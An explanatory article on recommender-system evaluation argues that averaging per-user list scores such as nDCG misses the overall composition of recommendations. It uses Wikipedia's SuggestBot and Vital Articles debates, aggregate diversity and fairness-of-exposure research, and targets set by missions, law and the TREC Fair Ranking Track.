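# Global versus per-item evaluation of recommender systems

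## How recommender systems are usually judged

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection and suggests them to particular people. Netflix has one for films, Spotify for songs and Amazon for products, and Wikipedia has several that suggest articles for volunteers to improve. Developers and researchers usually judge these systems by isolated evaluation, which scores each recommended item, or each user's list, without regard to what other users see. Global evaluation scores all recommendations to all users together by their composition, meaning the shares that go to each topic, group or region.

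### From past behaviour to a list

The foundations date from the early 1990s. As Castells and Jannach recount in *Recommender Systems* (2023), researchers at Xerox PARC built an email filter called Tapestry in 1992 that drew on other readers' opinions, and two years later the GroupLens project automated the idea for news. GroupLens treated recommendation as the filling of gaps in a table, with a row for each user, a column for each item and a rating in some of the cells. Castells and Jannach illustrate the task with five users and five items:

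| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? |
| User 2 | | 4 | 3 | | 5 |
| User 3 | | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| User 4 | 4 | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| User 5 | 3 | | 3 | 2 | |

The system has to recommend something to user 1, who has not rated items 4 and 5. User 2 agrees with user 1 on both items they have in common, and gave item 5 a 5. User 5 also agrees with user 1 on their two common items, and gave item 4 a 2. A method that copies the most similar user would predict 5 for item 5 and 2 for item 4, so it would recommend item 5. Working systems use a much larger number of similar users, or other statistical models, but they rely on the same kind of pattern in the ratings.

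Researchers call this collaborative filtering, because it relies on the behaviour of other users. Content-based methods use features of the items, such as a film's genre or the words of an article, to suggest things similar to what the user liked before. Most deployed systems combine the two. They depend much less on star ratings than GroupLens did and mainly use implicit feedback, meaning records of what people clicked, played or bought. These records are plentiful but noisy, since a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the product, and they seldom include explicit rejections.

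Whatever its inputs, a recommender system uses a scoring function, $f(u,i)$, which gives a number for each pair of user $u$ and item $i$. In a common design, every user and every item has a list of numbers, and the score comes from multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results. Engineers fit those numbers to past behaviour. The system then sorts the items by score and shows the user the top $N$. Catalogues can run to hundreds of millions of items, too many to rank directly, so large platforms first use a fast program to pick candidates and then a slower one to put them in order, as Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko explain in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023).

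Traditionally, $f(u,i)$ scores each item independently of the others in the list. Newer designs can score a list as a whole, for instance to avoid ten near-identical songs in a row, but each list is still for a single user.

### Where the test data come from

There are three ways to test a recommender. In an offline test, researchers take a log of past user behaviour, train the system on most of it (often 80% or more), and hide the rest. They then check how well the recommendations match the hidden part, without showing them to users. In a user study, volunteers try the system in a controlled setting and give their opinions. In an online test, usually an A/B test, a platform shows different versions to different live users and compares clicks, sales or subscriptions, typically over several weeks.

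Offline tests are by far the cheapest way to evaluate a recommender system. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a 2026 thesis, describes them as a first filter that removes weak candidates before anyone pays for a study with real people. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, a 2026 survey, reports that offline evaluation is now the dominant approach in research and that online evaluation remains largely inaccessible to academics. This reliance on offline tests is a weakness because, according to Castells and Jannach, offline results often correlate weakly or not at all with online results.

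### The usual scores

The oldest of the common measures is prediction error. Suppose a user's hidden ratings for three films are 5, 2 and 4 stars, and the system predicted 4, 2 and 2. The errors are 1, 0 and 2, so the mean absolute error is 1. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which gives about 1.29 here and makes large misses weigh more:

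$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(u,i)\in T}\big(f(u,i)-r(u,i)\big)^2}$$

In the formula, $T$ is the set of hidden ratings and $r(u,i)$ is the rating that user $u$ actually gave item $i$. Netflix judged entries by RMSE in the Netflix Prize, its million-dollar contest of 2006 to 2009, and much of the field tried to lower RMSE for almost two decades.

Users, however, mostly see lists rather than predicted ratings. Precision is the share of a list that the user accepts. If the system suggests five songs and the user plays two of them, precision is 2/5, or 0.4. Recall is the share of the user's accepted items that appear in the list. If the hidden log shows that the user played four songs in all, including those two, recall is 2/4, or 0.5. Neither number depends on the order of the songs within the list.

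Order matters, because people look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. The most popular score that takes account of order is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It starts from the DCG, a sum in which each item's value to the user, $rel_i$, counts for less the further down the list it stands at rank $i$:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad \text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

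If a user likes the second and third songs in a list of three, rank 2 contributes 1/1.58, or 0.63, and rank 3 contributes 1/2, so the DCG is 1.13. The best possible order would put the two liked songs first, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. The nDCG is 1.13/1.63, or about 0.69, compared with 1 for a perfect list.

In an offline test, "likes" means only that the song appears in the hidden part of the log. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard practice of treating items without recorded feedback as non-relevant. Recommending a song that the user would have loved but never came across therefore counts as a mistake.

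### From one user to an average

For precision, recall and nDCG, researchers compute a score for each user or session and then take the mean. If three users accept two, three and one of the five songs recommended to them, their precision scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and the system's score is 0.4. The score would be the same whether the three lists held fifteen different songs or the same five. Researchers often average prediction error over all the hidden ratings at once, but each error still concerns one user and one item.

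Jeunen and colleagues worked out what has to be true for offline discounted cumulative gain (DCG) to give an unbiased estimate of a live test's result. Two of the conditions are that the reward from showing an item in one session does not depend on the rankings in other sessions or on the other items in the same session. The researchers call these assumptions flawed, but adopt them because the problem is otherwise intractable.

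Normalising DCG before averaging it can change which system scores higher. Jeunen and colleagues give an example with two sessions. System A earns a DCG of 1.0 in both, while system B earns 0 in the first and 2.5 in the second. B has the higher average DCG, 1.25 against 1.00, but the lower average after normalisation, 0.36 against 0.64. Normalising divides each session's DCG by the highest DCG possible in that session, so a large gain can count for less than a small one if it comes from a session where a much higher DCG was possible.

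They also checked the measures against a week-long live experiment with over 40 million users on a short-video platform. For explicit signals such as likes, on the main feed under the existing ranking, daily DCG followed the live results closely (a correlation of 0.98), while daily nDCG moved in the opposite direction (−0.91). These correlations are based on only a handful of daily points. They also caution that a poor correlation over time does not make nDCG useless for comparing two systems, and when they compared an old and a new version, both measures got the direction of the difference right. Still, nDCG is a standard score in the field, and many researchers who report it have probably never checked it against live behaviour.

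### Recommenders that suggest work

The examples so far are about consumption. When a listener accepts a suggested song, neither the song nor the catalogue changes. Recommendations may later affect the catalogue indirectly, if musicians or film studios respond to what audiences choose.

A task-routing recommender suggests work to contributors. Wikipedia is the best-studied case. Volunteers write and edit its articles and mostly choose for themselves what to work on, but there is far more to do than they can manage. In *We Need a Woman in Music*, a study of how Wikipedia editors set priorities, Houtti, Johnson and colleagues (2022) note that only 5,822 of the more than 6 million articles in the English edition, about one in a thousand, had the highest quality rating in July 2020, despite some 5 million edits a month. They also cite earlier research by Warncke-Wang and colleagues, which found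 that articles on military history were better than reader demand would warrant and articles on LGBT issues were worse.

Several tools try to steer editors' work. SuggestBot picks articles that match an editor's past edits, while others propose articles to translate or give newcomers small structured tasks. When an editor accepts a suggestion, the article gains a source, a section or a clearer explanation. The recommender therefore directly affects the corpus, which is all the content on the platform. If most accepted suggestions concern military history, most of the improvement will be in military history articles.

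Improving a Wikipedia article probably requires much more of a person than playing a song, as Houtti, Johnson and colleagues (2023) note in *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms*. Designers therefore have a good reason to match suggestions to editors' interests, since editors may ignore dull ones. This also helps explain why, according to Houtti and colleagues, researchers have judged article recommenders largely by whether they increase the number of edits or keep editors from leaving. Both are sensible aims for a project that is short of labour, but edit counts don't distinguish between edits to neglected subjects and edits to subjects that Wikipedia already covers well.

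### What researchers say about current practice

Many researchers are dissatisfied with the standard scores. In 2011 Xavier Amatriain published a blog post titled "Recommender Systems: We're doing it (all) wrong". Amatriain objected, among other things, to treating the step from one star to two in users' ratings as equal to the step from four to five. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that little of substance has changed. nDCG, precision and recall have replaced RMSE, but researchers still tune their systems to reproduce a record of past behaviour. A system therefore scores well by recommending items that users had already found, and gets no credit for recommending a better item that they never saw.

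Said and colleagues take their figures from a systematic review of papers published between 2017 and 2022. In research that focused on evaluation, 32% of papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. The wider field is unlikely to do better, since one would expect papers about evaluation to take more care than usual. Measures of diversity, novelty and fairness remain rare. Said and colleagues call their essay a provocation, and some of its evidence is anecdotal, such as their complaint that reviewers reject human-centred work for lacking a better algorithm. They want evaluation to start from human goals and use several methods, and they doubt that any single new metric would help.

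*Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, edited by Bauer, Said and Zangerle, reports on a week-long seminar on evaluation that 41 researchers and practitioners attended in May 2024 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In it, a working group on theory describes how papers usually evaluate a system. Authors choose some metrics and some rival systems, report the average of each metric over users, and perhaps add a statistical test. They often justify this procedure by citing an earlier paper that used it. The group objects that the average can improve because of a handful of users while most people get worse recommendations than before, so it recommends that authors examine the whole distribution of scores. It also acknowledges that thorough evaluation takes time and computing power, and that for a low-stakes application it may be enough to see how the system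 performs once it is live.

The essay and the report are not independent, since all three of the essay's authors took part in the seminar. Their proposals also differ slightly. The theory group wants a distribution over users, with one score per person, which would show who gains and who loses from a new system but not which topics or creators the recommendations favour as a whole. Robin Burke, another contributor to the report, comes closer to that concern, observing that evaluation emphasises the people who receive recommendations and that the field has little consensus on how to measure the benefit to anyone else, such as those who supply the items or the organisation that runs the system.

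Houtti and colleagues also count Wikipedia itself as a stakeholder in its recommender systems, and propose judging a recommender by everything it suggests to all editors. These disagreements over metrics reflect a more basic question about what to evaluate. It could be a single prediction, one person's list, the pool of all recommendations, or the collection that exists after people have acted on them, and a system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

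## Why scores for separate items and lists miss the combined result

### Military history for one editor and for everyone

Houtti and colleagues use military history to show how good individual lists can produce a bad overall result. Recommending only military history to one editor who consistently finds it interesting is not necessarily bad. But recommending only military history to every editor is unlikely to serve any of the aims that editors have for Wikipedia as a whole, such as fair coverage of different regions, even though each editor might be just as happy with their list.

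The example rests on a finding that when experienced editors discuss which articles to improve first, they consider both how important a subject is in itself and what else is on their list. An article's priority therefore depends partly on other articles. Since a task-routing recommender influences which articles get improved, the value of one suggestion depends partly on the suggestions that go to other editors. Scoring each list separately misses this dependence. Houtti and colleagues conclude that evaluation should cover all the recommendations to all editors.

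They add that most research on Wikipedia's recommenders had not done this. Cosley and colleagues, for example, evaluated SuggestBot by asking each user to rate a single list and then combining the ratings. Houtti and colleagues call such evaluations incomplete. The ratings show whether editors like their suggestions, which matters a great deal because the editors are volunteers. But if every editor gave the top rating to a list of battles and generals, SuggestBot would get a perfect score even though it had recommended only military history.

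The same reasoning applies outside Wikipedia wherever someone has a stake in the total. *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* (Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, 2022) treats recommendation as allocating exposure, meaning the attention an item can expect given how often and how prominently a system shows it. A musician's income depends on exposure across all listeners, which can't be determined from any single listener's list.

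### Why an average of list scores cannot reward balance

Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, write the usual average of separate scores as a formula. With one list per user, it is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} m(L_u, u)$$

where $n$ is the number of users, $L_u$ is the list for user $u$, and $m$ is the score of that list for that user.

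Suppose user 1's list changes from $L_1$ to $L_1'$ while everyone else's stays the same. The other terms cancel, and $V$ changes by

$$\frac{m(L_1', 1) - m(L_1, 1)}{n}$$

This expression doesn't include any other user's list, so the best list for user 1 is the same whether the other users see military history, music or nothing. As Usunier and colleagues explain, ordinary recommenders likewise sort items by estimated relevance to the user, regardless of what the system has recommended to others.

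An average of list scores cannot, however, reward balance across editors, whatever the measure $m$. Suppose two editors each get one suggestion, from either military history or music, and the goal for Wikipedia is one of each. There are two mixed outcomes (the first editor gets military history and the second music, or the reverse) and two uniform ones (both get military history, or both get music). To reward balance, the average would have to be higher for both mixed outcomes than for both uniform ones. But the two mixed outcomes together contain the same four list scores as the two uniform ones, namely each editor's score for military history and each editor's score for music. The two totals are equal, so the mixed outcomes cannot both have higher averages than the uniform ones.

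The pool of recommendations can still turn out balanced if editors' interests happen to match what the community wants, since giving everyone what they like will then produce the right mix. The average score would not show whether this had happened.

Replacing the mean with another summary does not solve the problem. Like the theory group at Dagstuhl, Ekstrand and colleagues want researchers to look at the whole distribution of scores. But the median list score, the worst list score and a histogram of all the list scores are still based only on scores for single lists, so two systems could have identical histograms and recommend entirely different topics. Their proposal to examine how benefits are distributed among producers and other stakeholders is more useful here, because it requires researchers to add up what each producer receives across all users.

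A system can make its lists depend on each other and still not evaluate their combined result. *Growing Wikipedia Across Languages via Recommendation* (Wulczyn, West and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that suggested articles missing from one language edition to editors who might write them, and reports a test with 12,000 editors of French Wikipedia. The system offered each article to only one editor so that two people would not write the same article at once. The best list for one editor therefore depended on what others had received. Within that limit, the system aimed to maximize editors' average interest in their assigned articles. If all the editors had liked battles and enough battles had lacked articles, the system could have recommended only battles, with a different set for each editor.

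### A worked example

Suppose four editors get three suggestions each. All four like military history best, and each has a second interest in music, medicine, geography or film. System A suggests only military history articles, and editors accept each one with probability 0.10. System B gives each editor one military history article, also accepted with probability 0.10, and two articles from the editor's second interest, each accepted with probability 0.09.

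| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected edits per editor | 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.10 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.28 |
| Expected edits, all four editors | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Suggestions in military history | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Expected edits outside military history | 0 | 0.72 |

Per-list scoring favours A, by 0.30 to 0.28. Choosing B would reduce the expected edits by about 7% and move nearly two-thirds of the remaining edits to other subjects. Which system is better depends on what Wikipedia needs. A might well be better if Wikipedia's military history articles were in a terrible state, but the per-list scores would be the same whether or not they were.

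These probabilities are invented and higher than is realistic. In an experiment with SuggestBot in late 2022, Houtti and colleagues found that editors acted on about 1.5% of suggestions within 30 days.

### Similar scores, different pools

Real algorithms can differ in the same way. Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015), in *What recommenders recommend*, compared 13 methods on a set of 404,205 film ratings by 4,896 users. They made a top-ten list for every user and counted how many of the 963 films appeared in at least one list. Three of the methods were almost equally accurate:

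| Method | nDCG | Different films recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine (MCMC version) | 0.857 | 597 |
| Nearest neighbours, by user | 0.856 | 268 |
| SlopeOne | 0.854 | 122 |

These methods had nearly the same nDCG, although the first recommended nearly five times as many films as the last. The pattern also changed with the data. On a second set of ratings, from Yahoo, the factorization machine recommended only 29 of 1,041 films, while SlopeOne recommended 442 and the nearest-neighbour method 560. A developer therefore has to measure how many different items an algorithm recommends on their own platform, rather than rely on results from another.

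The algorithms in that comparison are now old, but nDCG is still an average of scores for single lists, so it doesn't measure how broad the pool of recommended items is, and similar scores are no evidence of similarly broad pools. A narrower pool is not always worse, since a shop may be content to sell more of fewer things. A count of different films is also only a rough guide to balance, because hundreds of them might appear just once.

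### Individual and aggregate diversity

Researchers have names for the two levels. Individual diversity is how varied one user's recommendations are. Aggregate diversity is how varied all users' recommendations are when pooled. As *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, explains, neither implies the other. All four combinations can occur:

| | Varied pool | Narrow pool |
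|---|---|---|
| **Varied lists** | Each editor gets a mixture of topics, and the mixtures differ | Every editor gets the same mixed list |
| **Narrow lists** | Each editor gets a single topic, different from the others' | Every editor gets only military history |

The least intuitive case is probably the one where each list is varied but all the lists together contain few different items. *FairMatch* (2020), a paper on raising aggregate diversity, gives the example of a system that recommends the same ten dissimilar items to everyone. Each list is highly varied, but a million users would see only ten items between them.

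Whether the pool is narrow depends on whether one counts items or topics. The pool in the example has few distinct items, but its mixture of topics is the same as in each list. When all lists are equally long, a topic's share of the pool is the average of its shares in the lists, so the pool can't be more dominated by one topic than the lists are on average. Varied lists make a pool that is narrow in topics only in comparison with what the pool could have held. A list of three suggestions is as varied as possible if it covers three topics, but a pool of twelve suggestions that covers the same three topics could have covered more.

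Designers often respond to monotonous recommendations by rewarding variety within each list. This still scores each list separately, so the earlier proof applies. Suppose that in System B all four editors had film as their second interest. Each list would still contain one military history article and two from another topic, with the same 0.28 expected edits and the same individual diversity. But the pool would cover two topics instead of five, with four articles on military history and eight on film.

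The two kinds of diversity can even move in opposite directions. *Testing the Impact of Semantics and Structure on Recommendation Accuracy and Diversity* (2020) reports that, in two sets of film data, longer recommendation lists always covered more types of film for the average user, but the diversity of the pool sometimes stayed the same or fell. The pool can become less diverse when the system adds the same genre to every list. Suppose four users each get one film, each from a different genre, so each genre makes up 25% of the pool. If the system then adds two films from a fifth genre, comedy, to every list, each list has two genres instead of one, but comedies make up eight of the twelve recommendations, or 67%.

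Houtti and colleagues propose aggregate diversity to capture these global considerations. It's a useful starting point, but communities don't always want a varied pool. If an encyclopedia already has too much good military history and too little of everything else, the most useful pool might leave out military history, even though including it would add variety.

### Aims that a fixed bonus can meet

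A developer might object that none of this requires evaluating the recommendations together. If Wikipedia wants more biographies of women, the system can add a bonus to the score of every such biography and change nothing else.

For that particular aim, the objection is correct. The number of women's biographies in the pool is the sum of the numbers in the separate lists. If $w(L_u)$ is the number in user $u$'s list and $b$ is the bonus for each one, the system's score becomes

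$$V_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\big[m(L_u,u) + b\,w(L_u)\big]$$

which is still an average of list scores. The proof above does not rule this out, because the aim is simply to have more of something, and each additional biography counts the same regardless of what else is in the pool.

Houtti and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind in SuggestBot. For about one suggestion in ten, SuggestBot had to choose the most relevant article that was also a biography of a woman or a non-binary person. This required no joint calculation or information about other editors' lists. Women's biographies made up 40.5% of the recommended biographies that editors worked on, compared with 28.8% and 30.0% in the same months of the two previous years. The comparison is with earlier years rather than with a separate group of editors, but the change is large.

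The objection fails for aims where an item's value falls as others like it join the pool:

| Aim | What one more suitable item adds | Is a fixed bonus enough? |
|---|---|---|
| More biographies of women | Always the same | Yes |
| More suggestions of poor-quality articles | Always the same | Yes |
| Women in half of all suggested biographies | A benefit below half, a cost above it | No |
| At least one article from every country | A benefit only if the country has none yet | No |
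| No two articles on nearly the same subject | Less if a similar article is already there | No |

For the four editors, adding a fixed bonus to the score of every article outside military history would not reliably produce System B's four military history articles and eight others. Suppose each editor has plenty of suitable articles in both interests. Military history scores 0.10, and the second interest scores 0.09 plus the bonus. All twelve suggestions are in military history if the bonus is below 0.01, and none are if it is above 0.01. At exactly 0.01 the scores tie, and the mixture depends on how the program breaks ties.

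On a real platform the change would be more gradual. Editors differ in how strongly they prefer one subject to another, so a rising bonus would switch some of them before others, and a developer could increase it until the pool had the right mixture. But tuning the bonus this way would involve global evaluation, because the developer would have to look at the pool to know when to stop, and check it again whenever editors' interests changed or the system ran short of suitable articles.

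If each further suggestion on a topic is worth less than the last, one way to score a list is to give each topic a credit of $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ suggestions. The first suggestion adds 1, the second adds 0.41 and the third adds 0.32. System A's twelve military history articles earn $\sqrt{12}$, or 3.46. System B has four articles in military history and two in each of four other topics, so it earns $\sqrt{4} + 4\sqrt{2}$, or 7.66. Usunier and colleagues apply functions of this shape, called concave, to the exposure of each item across all users. Once total exposure counts, the best ranking for one user depends on the rankings for everyone else. Their algorithm therefore adjusts the items' scores as it runs, so each item still has a kind of bonus, but one that depends on what the system has already shown to other people.

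The SuggestBot experiment also suggests a limit of fixed rules. Another part of the experiment promoted articles about the Global South, and about 20% of the Global South recommendations that editors acted on concerned India. Houtti and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, though the share may not be disproportionate, since India has roughly a fifth of the Global South's population. Still, the rule would not have prevented a share of 80%, because it treated every article about the Global South the same, no matter how many others covered the same country.

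### What pooled figures leave out

Evaluating only the pool also has a weakness, because the score stays the same when recommendations move from one user to another. Suppose System B mixed up its editors, so that the music enthusiast got the articles on medicine and the medical editor got the articles on film. The pool would contain the same twelve articles in the same proportions. But if editors accepted these misdirected suggestions with a probability of only 0.02, the expected number of edits per editor would fall from 0.28 to 0.14. This matters in practice for Wikipedia, where earlier research cited by Houtti and colleagues found that SuggestBot's personalised suggestions led to about four times as much editing as random ones.

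Pooled figures can also look balanced when every user sees only one topic. If one person reads only about politics, another only about sport, a third only about science and a fourth only about business, each topic makes up 25% of the pool. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a study with simulated users, allows for this by measuring the variety of each user's recommendations separately from the overlap between users and the share of the catalogue that the system recommends. Individual lists can narrow without the system as a whole narrowing, because users may settle into different niches.

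How much a narrow list matters depends on the system's purpose. It makes little difference to the quality of Wikipedia's articles whether four people each edit one topic or all four edit a bit of everything. For someone who relies on a news app, seeing only sport could be a serious loss, even if other people see politics. Even on Wikipedia, a narrow list may not reflect what an editor would enjoy. Houtti and colleagues imagine a man who likes editing biographies of any kind and edits those of the players while watching the 2022 World Cup final. A recommender that relied on his edit history might offer him more sport and more biographies of men, although he would gladly work on others. The pooled figures might still look fine if other editors received different topics.

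It is tempting to solve both problems at once by requiring every list to be balanced. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) includes a proof that this can be very costly. In a version with ten users and ten items, each user values a different favourite at 1 and each of the other nine items at 1/9. If the system shows everyone their favourite, each user gets a value of 1 and each item appears exactly once, so exposure is already equal. If instead every user's own recommendations must give the ten items equal exposure, the system has to pick an item at random for each person. The expected value per user drops to

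$$\frac{1}{10}\times 1 + \frac{9}{10}\times\frac{1}{9} = 0.2$$

The users lose 80% of the value, and the items' total exposure is the same as before.

A more sensible approach is to keep the two kinds of evaluation separate and give each a weight. Usunier and colleagues do this by adding a term for users' satisfaction to a term for the exposure of items. In the notation used here, the total is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} m(L_u,u) + \lambda\, G(\text{pool})$$

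where $G$ is the value of the pool and $\lambda$ is its weight. With the square-root credit from the earlier example, System B overtakes System A once $\lambda$ is greater than about 0.005. Below that, the extra 0.02 edits per editor count for more than the broader coverage. Someone still has to decide what $G$ should reward and how many edits a better mixture is worth, and Usunier and colleagues leave the choice of objective to whoever runs the system.

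## Who decides what the whole collection should look like

To score a pool of recommendations for balance, an evaluator needs a target composition, meaning the share each topic, group or region should have. Records of clicks and edits can't provide one because they show only what people have done so far. On most platforms, the company that runs the system could choose a target. Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief, so Houtti and colleagues turned to the arguments of volunteers who already try to set priorities for the whole encyclopedia.

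### The Vital Articles project

Vital Articles is a project on English Wikipedia in which volunteers list the subjects that most deserve an article of the highest quality. The list has five levels, of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 articles, and each level includes all the articles in the smaller ones. Editors propose changes on the project's talk pages, where others argue and vote, and the project's rules require consensus for any change.

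The project has no official power over what anyone edits. In April 2020 an editor proposed abolishing it, partly because it was not very active, but seven of the nine people who responded disagreed. They argued, among other things, that it helps identify articles that need attention.

Since then the volunteers have nearly completed the longest list, which had 44,118 articles in July 2020 and 49,849 in June 2026. Wikipedia's *Vital articles/Level 5* page also gives the number of places they have set aside for each subject:

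| Subject | Places | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14,300 | 28.6% |
| Biology and health sciences | 5,700 | 11.4% |
| Geography | 5,200 | 10.4% |
| Physical sciences | 4,800 | 9.6% |
| Society and social sciences | 4,400 | 8.8% |
| Arts | 3,850 | 7.7% |
| History | 3,300 | 6.6% |
| Technology | 3,250 | 6.5% |
| Everyday life | 2,450 | 4.9% |
| Philosophy and religion | 1,550 | 3.1% |
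| Mathematics | 1,200 | 2.4% |

The places for people include 1,950 for entertainers, directors, producers and screenwriters, 1,300 for scientists, inventors and mathematicians, and 500 for religious figures. These quotas set an explicit target only for the mix of subjects. The page has no quota for women or for people from any part of the world, although most of the arguments about balance that Houtti and colleagues found were about gender or geography.

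### The reasons editors give

Houtti and colleagues studied the project's discussions to find out how editors justify their choices. They took discussions from all five levels in turn and excluded comments that only said "support". Two researchers paraphrased the remaining statements until they had 300 paraphrases, which they grouped by the kind of reason the editor gave. By then, no new reasons were appearing.

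As a check, they did the same with 100 statements from *List of articles every Wikipedia should have*, a project that picks 1,000 subjects for new language editions to cover first. The same criteria appeared, although editors there raised geography much more often. One editor pointed out that the list had no calligraphers, even though calligraphy is arguably the most important art in Chinese and Muslim cultures.

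This is good evidence that the criteria are not specific to one list, but weaker evidence about ordinary editors, because the people in the second project are also very experienced, with a median of 10,713 edits. The method also drops reasons that come up only once or twice, including general reader interest. No editor defended an article by saying they would like to write about it, although SuggestBot chooses its suggestions mainly by personal interest.

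Five of the criteria concern the importance of the subject itself. Editors favour subjects that matter in everyday life, in culture or in history. One editor defended Sleep because it takes up a third of a person's life. Editors also want the subject's importance to last, and they prefer broad subjects to narrow ones, especially at the top levels.

The other three criteria depend on what else is on the list, and Houtti and colleagues call them global criteria.

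**Balance** means that two or more areas get fair shares of the list. One editor opposed adding Universe to the ten level 1 articles because, although the topic was important, it would worsen the list's bias towards science and technology. Another said that if Sport was added, the list should also include an activity dominated by women, perhaps dance.

**Non-redundancy** means that the list should not include an article on something its other articles already cover. This was the most common kind of argument. One editor also objected to Universe for this reason, because they thought Earth and Science already covered everything of interest in it. Another opposed Martin Luther King Jr. at level 3, arguing that Gandhi had laid the foundation for King's ideals.

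**Completeness** means the list covers every area it should, whatever the proportions. In the discussion about King, an editor noticed that women's rights was the only kind of activism missing and suggested the British suffragette Emmeline Pankhurst. Elsewhere, an editor wanted to keep Psychology at level 2 if Human behaviour was not added, so that the list would still cover the subject.

A target made up of shares can express balance fairly well, but the other two criteria much less well. Suppose a list has ten places for musicians and reserves half of them for women. Ten pop singers from the 1980s, five of them women, would meet the target, but they would be largely redundant and would leave out jazz and classical music. An evaluator who cares about redundancy and coverage needs finer categories or a direct measure of how much the articles overlap.

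### Michael Jackson or Édith Piaf

The criteria often conflict. In one discussion, an editor proposed adding Michael Jackson to level 3, the top 1,000 articles, calling him the pinnacle of pop music, a great influence on music videos and a lasting figure in dance. A second editor replied that the level had fewer than 150 people, and doubted that Jackson was among the 150 most vital to the course of human history. This editor added that Donald Trump was better known than Jackson and was not even in the top 2,000 people. A third editor would have preferred the French singer Édith Piaf "because we need a woman in music more than two male pop singers".

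Nobody in this exchange denied that Jackson was famous or influential. The first editor judged the proposal by cultural and enduring significance, the second by historical significance and the third by balance. The argument for Piaf depends on who is already on the list. If level 3 had included several women musicians, the third editor's reason would no longer have applied, though nothing about Piaf or Jackson would have changed.

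The criteria also leave open how much more important a man would have to be before his importance outweighed the gain in balance. Editors can discuss such cases one at a time, but a recommender needs a rule it can apply without discussion, such as a value for the weight $\lambda$ in the formula that combined users' satisfaction with the value of the pool.

### Targets from a mission or a law

Organisations can also derive targets from their stated purpose. The 2030 strategy of the Wikimedia movement, which includes Wikipedia and its sister projects, calls for knowledge equity, meaning the inclusion of knowledge and communities that structures of power and privilege have left out. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, tried to make this goal measurable in *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020). They studied more than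 250 references and sorted the gaps they found into those among readers, among contributors and in content. They acknowledge that defining a gap involves value judgments, and they decline to rank the gaps. The strategy therefore supports more work on neglected communities without specifying how much more.

Public broadcasters such as the BBC have a mission to serve everyone. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, take three principles from that tradition: reaching the whole public, offering diverse content, and strengthening cultural citizenship. Cultural citizenship roughly means that people can see their own culture represented and get to know other people's. Their proposed measure, commonality, is the degree to which recommendations familiarise a whole population of users with chosen categories of under-represented work, such as non-Western films.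 Human editors who answer to a wider community choose the categories.

This kind of target covers which users see which items, as well as each category's share of the pool. Non-Western films can make up 10% of the pool even if 10 out of 100 users get only those films and the other 90 get none. Commonality requires the recommender to spread them among all the users.

In tests on films, music and books, Ferraro and colleagues found that commonality did not correlate with existing measures of usefulness, diversity and fairness, so a system that scores well on those may still score poorly on commonality. Commonality also gave consistent results under different editorial policies. It is harder to decide who would appoint the editors on a commercial platform. A public broadcaster has at least a formal duty to the public, whereas a music service's editors would presumably answer to its owners.

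News researchers have derived targets from theories of democracy. *Recommenders with a Mission* (Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues, 2021) connects different models of democracy to different kinds of diversity. Under a participatory model, the voices in recommended news should reflect their proportions in society. A deliberative model gives each voice equal room, and a critical model favours marginalised voices. A newsroom therefore has to decide what role it wants to play in a democracy before it can judge whether its recommendations are diverse enough.

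Legislators can also impose a target. Since its revision in 2018, the European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has required member states to ensure that on-demand services such as Netflix keep at least a 30% share of European works in their catalogues and give those works prominence. Services with a small audience or turnover are exempt. The 30% applies to the catalogue, not to what viewers see, and the directive sets no figure for prominence. A service could meet the share with films that its recommender rarely showed, although it might then break the vaguer duty of prominence. The European Commission must submit an evaluation of the directive by 19 December 2026 and may propose changes.

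Most regulation of recommenders does not go this far. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) explain in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users the main criteria behind their recommendations. A platform can meet that requirement whatever mix of content it recommends.

### What counts as balanced

People who agree that regions or genders should be balanced may still disagree about which shares count as balanced. This problem came up at TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems that the US standards agency NIST organises. In TREC's 2021 Fair Ranking Track, research teams ranked Wikipedia articles on a given topic for volunteers looking for ones to work on. The organisers scored the rankings on relevance and on how attention would be divided among articles about different continents and, for biographies, different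 genders.

Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, explain why they rejected two obvious targets. If they had used the existing shares of relevant articles, they would have rewarded systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases. Equal shares for every group would have ignored real differences in relevance, since a project about Japanese railways, for example, has no reason to give Europe as much attention as Asia. They also had no good data on what the shares would be if neither Wikipedia nor society had these biases. They settled on an average:

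$$\text{target share} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of relevant articles} + \text{share of world population}\right)$$

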